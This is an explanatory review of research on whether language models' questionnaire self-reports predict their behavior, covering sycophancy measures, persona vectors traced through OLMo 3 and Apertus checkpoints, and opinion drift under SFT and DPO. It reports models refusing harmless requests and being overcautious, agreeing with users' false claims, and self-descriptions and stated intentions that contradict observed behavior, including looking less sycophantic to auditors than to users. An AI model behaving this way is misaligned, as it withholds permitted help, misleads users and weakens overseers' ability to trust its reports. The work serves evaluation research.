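To find out whether a repeatable questionnaire score is related to behavior, researchers have to question models about themselves and also give the same models tasks. If the results didn't match, questionnaires would be unreliable tests of drift. They would show a change of character when training had altered only a model's self-description, which no user would notice, and show no change when training had altered only its behavior.

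### Steadier answers after training

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first examined how assistant training affects self-reports. They gave six base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and their instruction-tuned versions a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every question 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (background instructions that come before the conversation) and three temperature settings (which control how random the choice of words is).

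The tuned models' answers varied 40% less than the base models' on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. The drop was significant for all six traits except agreeableness. On average, the tuned models also scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one lower on neuroticism. The correlations between their traits were closer to those seen in people. For instance, self-regulation fell as neuroticism rose, a link the base models didn't reliably show.

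Some of this is unsurprising, because a base model may not have learned to answer a questionnaire and its choices can be rather haphazard. Training it to answer questions would probably make its scores more stable on any questionnaire, even a meaningless one.

### Five tests of behavior

Han and colleagues then tested the behavior of the six tuned models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. In a word-pairing test of implicit bias, it matched terms for two social groups, such as typically Black and typically white names, with good and bad attributes. The researchers used factual questions to measure honesty, checking whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether its confidence stayed the same when it reviewed the answer. In the sycophancy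 test, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and was scored on how often it switched to the user's side.

Research on people predicts whether most of these behaviors should increase or decrease with each trait. In the models, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance should make only about 5% significant, so some of the links may be real. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

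Links were somewhat more likely to run in the human direction in larger models. The share that did was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43 to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above 50%, and with 12 models, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is roughly one in four.

The figures for single models are also narrower than they seem, because they compare one model with itself across the 27 settings. They show whether a model that describes itself as more agreeable at one temperature or under one prompt also conforms more there. Developers more often want to know whether models that call themselves more agreeable than other models also conform more than those models do. Training that makes self-reports more repeatable also makes the single-model test harder to pass, because it leaves less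 variation across settings to predict behavior from.

The persona experiment avoids that problem because Han and colleagues changed the self-reports deliberately. They told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt. Self-reported agreeableness rose strongly each time, but the models' tendency to side with the user changed little and inconsistently. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control raised self-reported self-regulation but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned over. A questionnaire given before and after such an instruction would have shown a large change in character, even though these two behaviors changed very little.

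### Questions written for models

A Big Five questionnaire may be the wrong instrument. If traits such as extraversion describe people well but assistants badly, the problem is the choice of traits, and questions about what assistants actually do might work.

Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, covering 12 tendencies that include sycophantic agreement, refusing harmless requests and adding detail that nobody asked for. Each tendency had 20 statements to agree or disagree with and five scenarios with a choice of four responses. The 25 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

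Factor analysis sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five factors:

- responsiveness, which means adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference, which means staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness, which means being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness, which means being original and opinionated
- verbosity, which means adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help

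Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor. The congruence coefficient φ between two halves of the runs was at least 0.957, just above Contreras's 0.95 threshold for treating two factors as equivalent. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so the high φ mainly shows that models repeat their answers. Leaving out one developer at a time is a stricter test, and most of the factor structure held, though φ for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

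To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave a model the chance to be, say, wordy or overcautious, and collected five responses to each from every model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses. Three LLM judges rated all of them, except those from their own developers' models. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
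|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings explains little of the gap. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so even a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at no more than 0.55 to 0.78. Correcting for noise in both measures still leaves the correlations for four of the five factors between −0.18 and 0.26.

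Guardedness is the most telling failure of self-report because it had the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between people and LLM judges. Observers could evidently tell which models were cautious, but the models' self-reports didn't reflect this. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

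Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction for noise, but the 95% interval around the 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming the correlation would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with response length in words and at 0.35 with the number of unrequested offers of further help.

The average correlation across the five factors is 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate average correlation. The data are less decisive for individual factors. For responsiveness, they are compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.46.

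Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire format. Contreras measured each of the 12 tendencies with both statements and scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Scores that depend this much on question format are unlikely to predict behavior in ordinary chat.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favorable conclusion about four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They found that the models' answers generally met the usual criteria for validity, including predictive validity. But they tested predictive validity by using some answers to predict others. For example, they used a model's ratings of how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations were to predict its stated intention to shop there. Each model also based its answers partly on its earlier ones, which encourages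 consistency. The study is evidence that models can fill in a survey coherently, but not evidence about whether they act in line with their answers.

### When LLM judges agree with the questionnaire

LLM judges are much cheaper than people, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.51 on average. On responsiveness, however, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would probably have declared the responsiveness scale valid.

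It is possible to work out how odd this is. Suppose a single real quality lies behind all three scores, and that self-report, judges and people reflect it with strengths a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. The three correlations would then be

self-report and judges = ab, judges and people = bc, self-report and people = ac

Multiplying the first two correlations gives ab²c, which can't be larger than ac, so the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was 0.18, which suggests that judges and self-reports share something that human raters don't respond to.

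With 25 models, this shortfall could still be due to chance. The direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras didn't correct it for the other comparisons in the study, so it is better treated as a warning than as an established bias.

Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between judges' ratings and self-reports to 0.67, so these features don't explain the pattern. Perhaps models trained on similar feedback share an idea of what a good assistant is like, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The standard precaution of checking that several judges agree would not expose a bias they all share.

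LLM judges have a more obvious weakness when rating verbosity, where their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. If an update makes a model's answers longer, LLM judges may report a much bigger increase in verbosity than users would. Using the same judge before and after training doesn't solve this, because a judge's bias cancels out only if training doesn't change the feature that triggers it.

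LLM judges that agree with people about one trait may also disagree with them about another. In the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, LLM judges and psychologists agreed closely about ADHD symptoms. In Contreras's study, agreement between judges and people ranged from 0.63 for guardedness to 0.25 for deference, but the human ratings of deference were among the least reliable.

### Asking about one specific act

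Much of the team behind *The Personality Illusion* later argued that its test had been too hard. In people, too, a broad trait rarely correlates above about 0.20 with a specific behavior. The theory of planned behavior, which is standard in social psychology, focuses instead on a person's intention to do a particular thing in a particular situation, which correlates with behavior at about 0.47.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, applied this idea to 11 models and the same kinds of task as before. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. Each questionnaire had two versions that presented opposite policies, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain. Varying the version, temperature, prompt and random seed gave 54 observations per model,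 and the correlations were calculated across those observations within each model.

The researchers tested each model both with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and with the task in a new conversation that did not include the questionnaire. They also correlated the results from the two setups to see whether the self-reports and the behavior were consistent.

| Task | Link in one conversation | Link across separate conversations | Repeatability of self-report | Repeatability of behavior |
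|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the link averaged 0.40 over the first three tasks, about as strong as in people. For the Big Five, it was no higher than 0.07 on those tasks under the same conditions. Only three of 88 correlations with a Big Five trait were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

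Specific questions work better, but a link between answers and actions within one conversation has two possible explanations. The model may have a tendency that shows in both, or the questionnaire, still in view when the task begins, may act as a mild instruction. Separate conversations are the better guide to ordinary use, where nobody asks an assistant about its intentions first. In these, the link remained only where something outside the prompt seemed to keep the behavior stable.

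The most consistent and strangest result was on implicit bias. The more firmly a model said it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were. This reversal was strongest in the two Claude models, at −0.97 and −0.95. Giving the questionnaire first made little difference to the pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that training produced both the stated intention and the bias, and they compare the reversal to what happens when people's efforts to suppress a prejudice backfire.

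The scoring may account for some of this. One version of the questionnaire was about sorting without bias and the other about sorting quickly by intuition, and the researchers adjusted the sign of the behavior score to match the version. Suppose a model with a fixed bias of 0.6 endorses the unbiased policy and rejects the intuitive one. Its strong intention is paired with a score of −0.6 and its weak intention with +0.6, so the correlation is perfectly negative even though the bias never changed. The researchers report that the link also held up in a check on the contrast between the two versions, so the scoring is probably not the whole explanation. Either way, an auditor who relied on the stated intention would be misled.

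Self-reports predicted behavior best for honesty. A model's stated attitude toward giving well-calibrated confidence still predicted how it handled confidence in a separate conversation, at 0.53. However, the behavior in this task was largely the model rating its own confidence, which is close to another self-report. This is less impressive than a link between a self-rating and, for example, giving in to a user.

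For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behavior disappeared. The self-reports were reasonably consistent when repeated, but the behavior was not. In Qwen3 235B, behavior with the questionnaire in the same conversation correlated at −0.96 with behavior without it. A model that has just endorsed independent judgment seems to hold to its answer while that endorsement is in the conversation, and the effect seems to end with the conversation. If safety auditors ask a model about sycophancy and test for it in the same conversation, the model could therefore appear less sycophantic than its users will find it.

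The repeatability of −0.02 is a correlation across settings within one model, so it means only that the differences between settings don't recur. The model's overall rate of giving in could still be stable. A model that gives in 30% of the time on average, with random variation around that rate, would produce the same figure.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more repeatable in three quarters of model-task combinations, but it didn't establish a link in any of the other nine models. On honesty, it weakened the existing link from 0.53 to 0.38.

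Kocielnik and colleagues still consider self-reports useful for choosing between models, because differences in self-report between the models they tested correlated with differences in behavior. This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlations that Contreras found across 25 models. The more specific questions might explain the difference, but 11 models are too few to tell.

### Sycophancy is more than one behavior

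Questionnaire answers can also be weakly linked to behavior because the trait's name covers several different behaviors. The two Caltech-led studies measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma. Other researchers measure it by whether a model praises bad essays, agrees with false claims, or fails to mention the other side of an argument.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the sycophantic behaviors they described by whether they concerned the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they were explicit or implicit. Open agreement with a user's factual error was described in 44 of the papers, while one described implicit deference to a user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard of feedback.

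They also asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviors were. The average ratings were highly reliable, at 0.960, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184. These figures are compatible because averaging removes individual disagreement. If one rater has reliability r₁, the average of k raters has

rₖ = k · r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · r₁)

and with k = 106 and r₁ = 0.184 this comes to 0.96. So the high figure reflects the number of experts, and any one researcher who designs a sycophancy test may draw the boundary somewhere quite different from the next.

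Benchmarks that define sycophancy differently can rank the same model in opposite ways. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing when giving advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. If an update changed only how Gemini responds to factual disputes, SycEval could show a large improvement while ELEPHANT showed none.

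Syco-bench, an online benchmark, runs four tests on the same models. They measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position toward the user's, favors ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Models differed substantially on each test, but scores on different tests were only weakly related. The benchmark's page suggests that the tests may capture independent parts of sycophancy, or that some may not measure it very well. Noise in the tests could also weaken the correlations.

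Evidence from inside models makes the first explanation more plausible. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, gave models simple questions together with a user's claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the claim. They then compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user.

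For each behavior, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and took the difference between two averages:

w = average activation with the behavior − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of the resulting direction, w, to the activations should make the behavior more frequent. If all sycophancy had one source, adding one direction would change every form of it. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, adding the direction for agreeing with false claims changed how often the model did so by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over its layers. The other behaviors changed by at most about one point on average. The behaviors were less separate in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

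Agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims were separable inside the model, although its words can be identical in both cases. Their directions were nearly the same in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) and almost unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Training that discourages agreement without distinguishing the two could therefore reduce agreement with true claims.

The experiment shows that a researcher can change one behavior without changing the others, but not that ordinary training does so. If people who compare answers tend to prefer both praise and agreement, preference optimization may well increase the two together. They would then look like one trait across models, even though they have separate directions within each model.

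Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, split sycophancy by apparent motive: keeping the peace, seeking approval and avoiding conflict. They put a Gemma 2 model through 948 social situations and could tell the three apart perfectly from its activations. But different persona instructions would leave different traces in almost any model. The version without personas is a better test because the situations alone had to bring out the motives, and accuracy there was still 96.7%. However, GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the replies, identified the condition correctly just 57.8% of the time, and the three motives shared a dominant common direction. Separate scores for motives that lead to much the same replies would add little to a measure of what users experience.

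Sycophancy looks best described as one broad trait with narrower parts. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses people's ratings of conversations with chatbots. Three correlated factors, which Ye and colleagues list as uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, fitted those ratings significantly better than one, but there was also evidence of a single overall construct. This resembles the Big Five, where each broad trait contains narrower ones, so an overall score can be useful as long as its parts stay correlated.

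### What a valid measure would need

A valid measure of a trait would start from how the model behaves in new conversations where no one asks about the trait. It would score narrow behaviors separately before combining them. Two different tests of the same behavior should agree more closely than tests of different behaviors. Researchers also need to know how precise the tests are, so they can tell how small a change the tests would detect.

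Where self-report is unavoidable, as with a model's confidence in its own answers, the responses need screening first. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, borrowed this step from clinical psychology, where tests include checks for people who exaggerate or answer without regard to the question. Twenty models answered 524 questions and decided after most of them whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Of the four models that failed the screening, one kept 97% of its wrong answers, and another, DeepSeek-R1, tended to withdraw its right ones. Even among the 16 that passed, the decision to keep an answer correlated with its being right at only 0.18 on average, so passing the screening does not show that a model judges its own answers well.

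*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) builds profiles from patterns in models' behavior instead of from self-reports or human trait factors. It uses established facets of personality only to make sure that the test situations are varied enough. This avoids assuming that human traits fit models, but such a profile still has to predict what a model does in situations outside the test.

The current measures that come closest to being valid are narrow. For agreement with false claims, a test like the one by Vennemeyer and colleagues uses questions with known right answers and excludes those the model can't answer anyway. The score therefore hardly depends on a judge's opinion, but the test covers only one form of sycophancy. For praise, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* can distinguish a highly sycophantic chatbot from a restrained one, but the researchers designed those two to differ, and successive versions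 of an assistant may be much more alike.

For traits like guardedness, which have no right answer, human ratings of actual responses are the best option, but they are expensive. Contreras had a median of 37 ratings per model, which gave a reliability of 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for deference. By the formula for averaging raters, reaching 0.90 would take about 200 ratings per model for guardedness and about 740 for deference, if the extra ratings were as informative as the existing ones. Most researchers will use LLM judges instead. They would need human ratings of a sample of responses for every trait, from the model both before and after training, because a change in the model's style may also change the size of the judge's error.

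## Following one model through its saved checkpoints

Researchers need a model's saved checkpoints to tell when its traits appeared or which stage of training changed them, because tests of the finished model can't show this. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, so the evidence comes from a few open models of modest size, mainly OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, a multilingual model from Switzerland.

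Early checkpoints are hard to test because they can barely write a sentence, and even a finished base model answers questionnaires erratically. Researchers can instead look for a trait in the model's activations.

### How to extract and use a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a particular trait. Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for finished assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models by having them continue a text instead of following an instruction. For the trait "evil", the steps are:

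1. Write pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex. In one he intends to cause harm, and in the other he has a strong ethical compass.
2. Follow each description with the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet full of cash, and let the model continue. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations make 100 combinations.
3. Have an LLM judge score each continuation from 0 to 100 for how well it expresses the intended character and for coherence. Keep only those that score above 50 on both.
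4. Record the model's activations at one layer while it writes each remaining continuation, and average them.

As with the directions for sycophancy that Vennemeyer and colleagues computed, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages,

v = m⁺ − m⁻

where m⁺ is the average activation for the evil Alex and m⁻ the average for the good one. To steer a model, the researchers add the vector to its activations while it writes:

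h′ = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer. Dividing by ‖v‖ leaves only the direction, so c sets the strength of the push. At c = 0.5 the push is half as long as a typical activation. Multiplying by μ keeps the strength comparable across checkpoints, because activations change a lot in size during training. A negative c pushes the other way, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a possible remedy for unwanted traits that fine-tuning has introduced.

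The steering effect is the resulting change in the trait score:

Δ = score with steering − score without steering

Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged it over 20 new situations that didn't describe Alex's character, using ten continuations of each. They also tried random directions, and vectors computed after shuffling the continuations' labels. Both had effects near zero, while the effects of the real vectors were 3 to 10 times larger.

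### Traits in the first 0.22% of pretraining

The researchers used this method to study evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The checkpoints range from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training.

The first two checkpoints gave no vectors, because their text was incoherent or didn't express the trait. At the next one, after 12.6 billion tokens, three of the four vectors worked. Steering raised the score by 9.7 points for evil, 12.1 for sycophancy and 16.9 for impoliteness. This checkpoint is within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The onset could be earlier, since the method only works once a model can write fluently. The humor vector took longer to work and stayed weak, with an effect of 5.3 points at the end of pretraining.

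After that, the effects fluctuate more than they grow. For sycophancy, the effect was 7.2 points after 210 billion tokens, 42.5 after 415 billion and 13.6 after 3 trillion. Between the last two checkpoints, less than 1% of training apart, it fell from 36.2 to 16.2. With only 20 situations, much of this is probably noise. The evil vector moved the final base model by 16.5 points in the main results but by 11.2 in another part of the study, so a five-point gap between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real change.

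The direction of the vectors changed more steadily. The researchers compared each vector u with the final one, v, by cosine similarity,

cos = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It started at about 0.3 and rose through pretraining, with the largest changes early on. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so 0.3 is a real resemblance. But it also means that the two vectors are about 73 degrees apart.

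How much of that gap is drift depends on how much the vectors vary at a single checkpoint. Replacing the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed them, and the two versions had similarities of at least 0.93. The kind of text had a much larger effect. When the researchers also extracted evil vectors from dialogues and from short stories, the similarities between the three versions were all below 0.5, even though each could steer the model. Two vectors from the same checkpoint can therefore differ almost as much as a vector from the start of training differs from the final one.

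The content of the traits also changed. The researchers sorted the evil continuations by motive and found that sadism (harm for pleasure) became more common during pretraining. Among the sycophantic continuations, indirectness (avoiding a problematic view instead of addressing it) became rarer. Sadism also increased in Apertus, but indirectness didn't decline there. This is a small problem of structural consistency, since "evil" doesn't mean quite the same thing at different checkpoints.

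### Steering the finished assistant

The researchers next took vectors from pretraining and used them to steer the finished OLMo assistant, which had since been through SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. They conclude that even very early vectors remain effective. Their figures support this well for late vectors but only partly for early ones:

| Trait | Earliest vector | Vector from the end of pretraining | Assistant's own vector |
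|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 4.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impoliteness | 0.8 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humor | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The numbers are steering effects on the 100-point scale. The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect of 0.09 points, which no user would notice. It was presumably significant only because the unsteered assistant scored almost exactly zero every time. For impoliteness, no vector from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had a significant effect, and the first that did came from about halfway through pretraining. Sycophancy was the only trait whose earliest vector changed the assistant's behavior by an amount that might matter.

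The vectors from the end of pretraining steer the assistant 13% to 58% as strongly as the assistant's own vectors do. The comparison is rougher for impoliteness, because the researchers used a different layer and steering strength. Post-training evidently keeps part of these directions and changes the rest.

The replication on the 8-billion-weight Apertus covered 15 checkpoints. The earliest available, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, gave working vectors for evil and impoliteness. Sycophancy and impoliteness vectors from late checkpoints moved the Apertus assistant by more than 20 points, while evil vectors from every checkpoint moved it by less than 10. The results were again uneven across checkpoints. The sycophancy vector from 1.68 trillion tokens moved the assistant by 30.5 points, the one from 2.1 trillion by 0.2 and the one from 2.94 trillion by 16.8. Anyone who had tested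 only the 2.1-trillion-token checkpoint would have concluded that the sycophancy direction did not carry over.

### Ability and default behavior

Successfully steering a model along a direction shows that the model can express a trait, but not that its default character has stayed the same. The steering effect is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so it doesn't measure the default level. Suppose a model scores 5 for sycophancy at one checkpoint and 50 at a later one, and steering raises these scores to 25 and 70. The effect is 20 points at both checkpoints, even though the default score rose by 45.

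Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it shows. But for a user, how strongly it shows is most of what matters, because an assistant that is capable of cruelty but never shows it has a very different character from one that is cruel every day.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked default behavior directly by measuring at each checkpoint how readily models deferred to users or gave in to them. The timing differed between models. OLMo 3 began to yield much more in mid-training, a late part of pretraining, when its developers introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon, which has 3.7 billion weights, already deferred and gave in at its first measured checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52. Apertus's score on one measure of yielding varied between 0.08 and 0.26 during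 pretraining. SFT then raised it from 0.10 to 0.27, and the finished assistant scored 0.30.

Apertus had a working sycophancy vector after 630 billion tokens, about 4% of the way through pretraining, but its default tendency to yield to users rose clearly only at supervised fine-tuning. A developer who monitored only the vectors could not have told when users would start to notice the sycophancy.

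The same study compared base models with their finished versions in 29 model lines. The median change in yielding was 0.11, with increases in some lines and decreases in others. In most of these lines the base model already deferred and gave in to some degree, so post-training only adjusted the tendency.

### Opinions during post-training

Post-training is easier to follow, because the model can answer questions throughout. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how models' opinions changed during SFT and preference optimization. They used four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

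At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging over the answers and questions gives v(T, s), the model's probability of stance s on topic T. The drift magnitude is the change in that probability from the start of a training phase, t, to its end, t′:

M = v(T, s) at t′ − v(T, s) at t

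Drift time measures how quickly the change happens:

drift time = steps until v comes close to its highest or lowest value / all steps in the phase

where "close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that value. If immigration answers go from 30% neutral to 60% neutral, M is 0.30, and if they get there a tenth of the way through, the drift time is 0.1. The magnitude compares only the endpoints, so a stance that rises and then falls back counts as unchanged.

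For SFT, the researchers trained each model on either WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which consists of synthetic tasks and answers. On WildChat, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. This drift time corresponds to the first checkpoint after the start. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, out of about 6,000, so the change may have been even faster. On Alpaca, the same model's share of neutral answers rose by only 0.01, while its share of supportive answers rose by 0.15.

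These shifts match the training data. Of the examples that touched on the topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. However, the researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, and 62% were in the style of a refusal rather than a balanced opinion. Much of the apparent change in the model's values may therefore be a tendency to decline to answer.

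### How small is the effect of preference optimization?

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used sets of preference data, with PPO, DPO or SimPO. They conclude that this caused little or no drift. Their own results for UltraFeedback are less clear:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
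| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | Support | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Climate action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

A shift of 0.27 means that the stance changed in about one answer in four. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did. The researchers present the SFT increase, 0.15, as evidence that SFT shapes values. Neutral answers became rarer in all nine combinations of topic and method, by 0.13 on average.

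With 50 questions per topic, some of the smaller changes could be noise. If the probability of a stance varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.08. Asking the same questions both times reduces the error in the difference. A change of 0.05 is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but 0.27 almost certainly isn't noise. It would be fair to describe these results as smaller than the effect of SFT on WildChat, but "minimal" is too strong.

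### Preference data with a stronger contrast

Preference optimization may have moved opinions so little because the data gave it little reason to. DPO trains the model to lower this quantity for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before DPO, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers support immigration and differ only in tone, the training mostly changes the tone. Bhatia and colleagues found that in most pairs from both datasets, the two answers had nearly the same stance.

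They tested this explanation by making a dataset of strongly contrasting answers. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. The supporting answer was marked as preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other.

DPO now had a very large effect. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90 when the preferred answers opposed it, and support by 0.84 when they supported it. The corresponding increases on immigration were 0.46 and 0.53. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans toward and moves it only partway toward others. The immigration results fit this, but on abortion DPO moved the model almost entirely to whichever side the preferred answers took.

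The other methods had less effect. PPO, which penalizes the model for departing from its earlier answers, moved no stance by more than 0.14. SimPO raised support for abortion by 0.43 but moved most opposing stances very little. The researchers attribute these differences to the methods, but they also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two. Their additional checks varied the PPO penalty, β and a SimPO setting but not the learning rate, so it may explain part of the difference.

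The reported results for the models trained on Alpaca also conflict with the account of PPO, but they are too unreliable to test it. They show PPO raising opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. But the published magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen versions are identical to the last digit on every topic. That is practically impossible for two different models, so at least one set must be wrong.

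The experiment shows that preference optimization can override opinions that SFT has established. Whether it does depends on the data and settings.

### Which stage changes character more?

Bhatia and colleagues give SFT the main role, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training suppresses harmful traits mainly at DPO. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Bhatia and colleagues recorded the opinions that models expressed by default, while the "suppression" at DPO is a weaker response to steering.

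Even as a finding about steering, it depends on which vectors the researchers used. The published results allow a comparison between the vectors that they extracted from each post-trained model itself and the average effect of the pretraining vectors, of which there were 15 for each trait except humor, with 13:

| Trait | Own vector, after SFT | Own vector, after DPO | Pretraining vectors, after SFT | Pretraining vectors, after DPO |
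|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 32.3 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Sycophancy | 41.5 | 26.1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Impoliteness | 2.5 | 17.8 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| Humor | 23.3 | 11.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Both kinds of vector weakened at DPO for evil and humor, including all 15 pretraining vectors for evil. The results for the other two traits conflict. The SFT model's own impoliteness vector hardly worked, which the researchers take as a sign that SFT suppresses rudeness. Yet one vector from late pretraining moved the same model by 36.4 points. A good rudeness vector may just be hard to extract from a model recently trained to be polite, although the two vectors were also applied at different layers and strengths.

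The model's own sycophancy vector had a weaker effect at DPO, while 13 of the 15 pretraining vectors had a slightly stronger one. The model's default behavior changed much more. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the same three post-training checkpoints and found that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at DPO and stayed high afterward. The weaker effect of the model's own vector therefore did not mean that the model had become less sycophantic.

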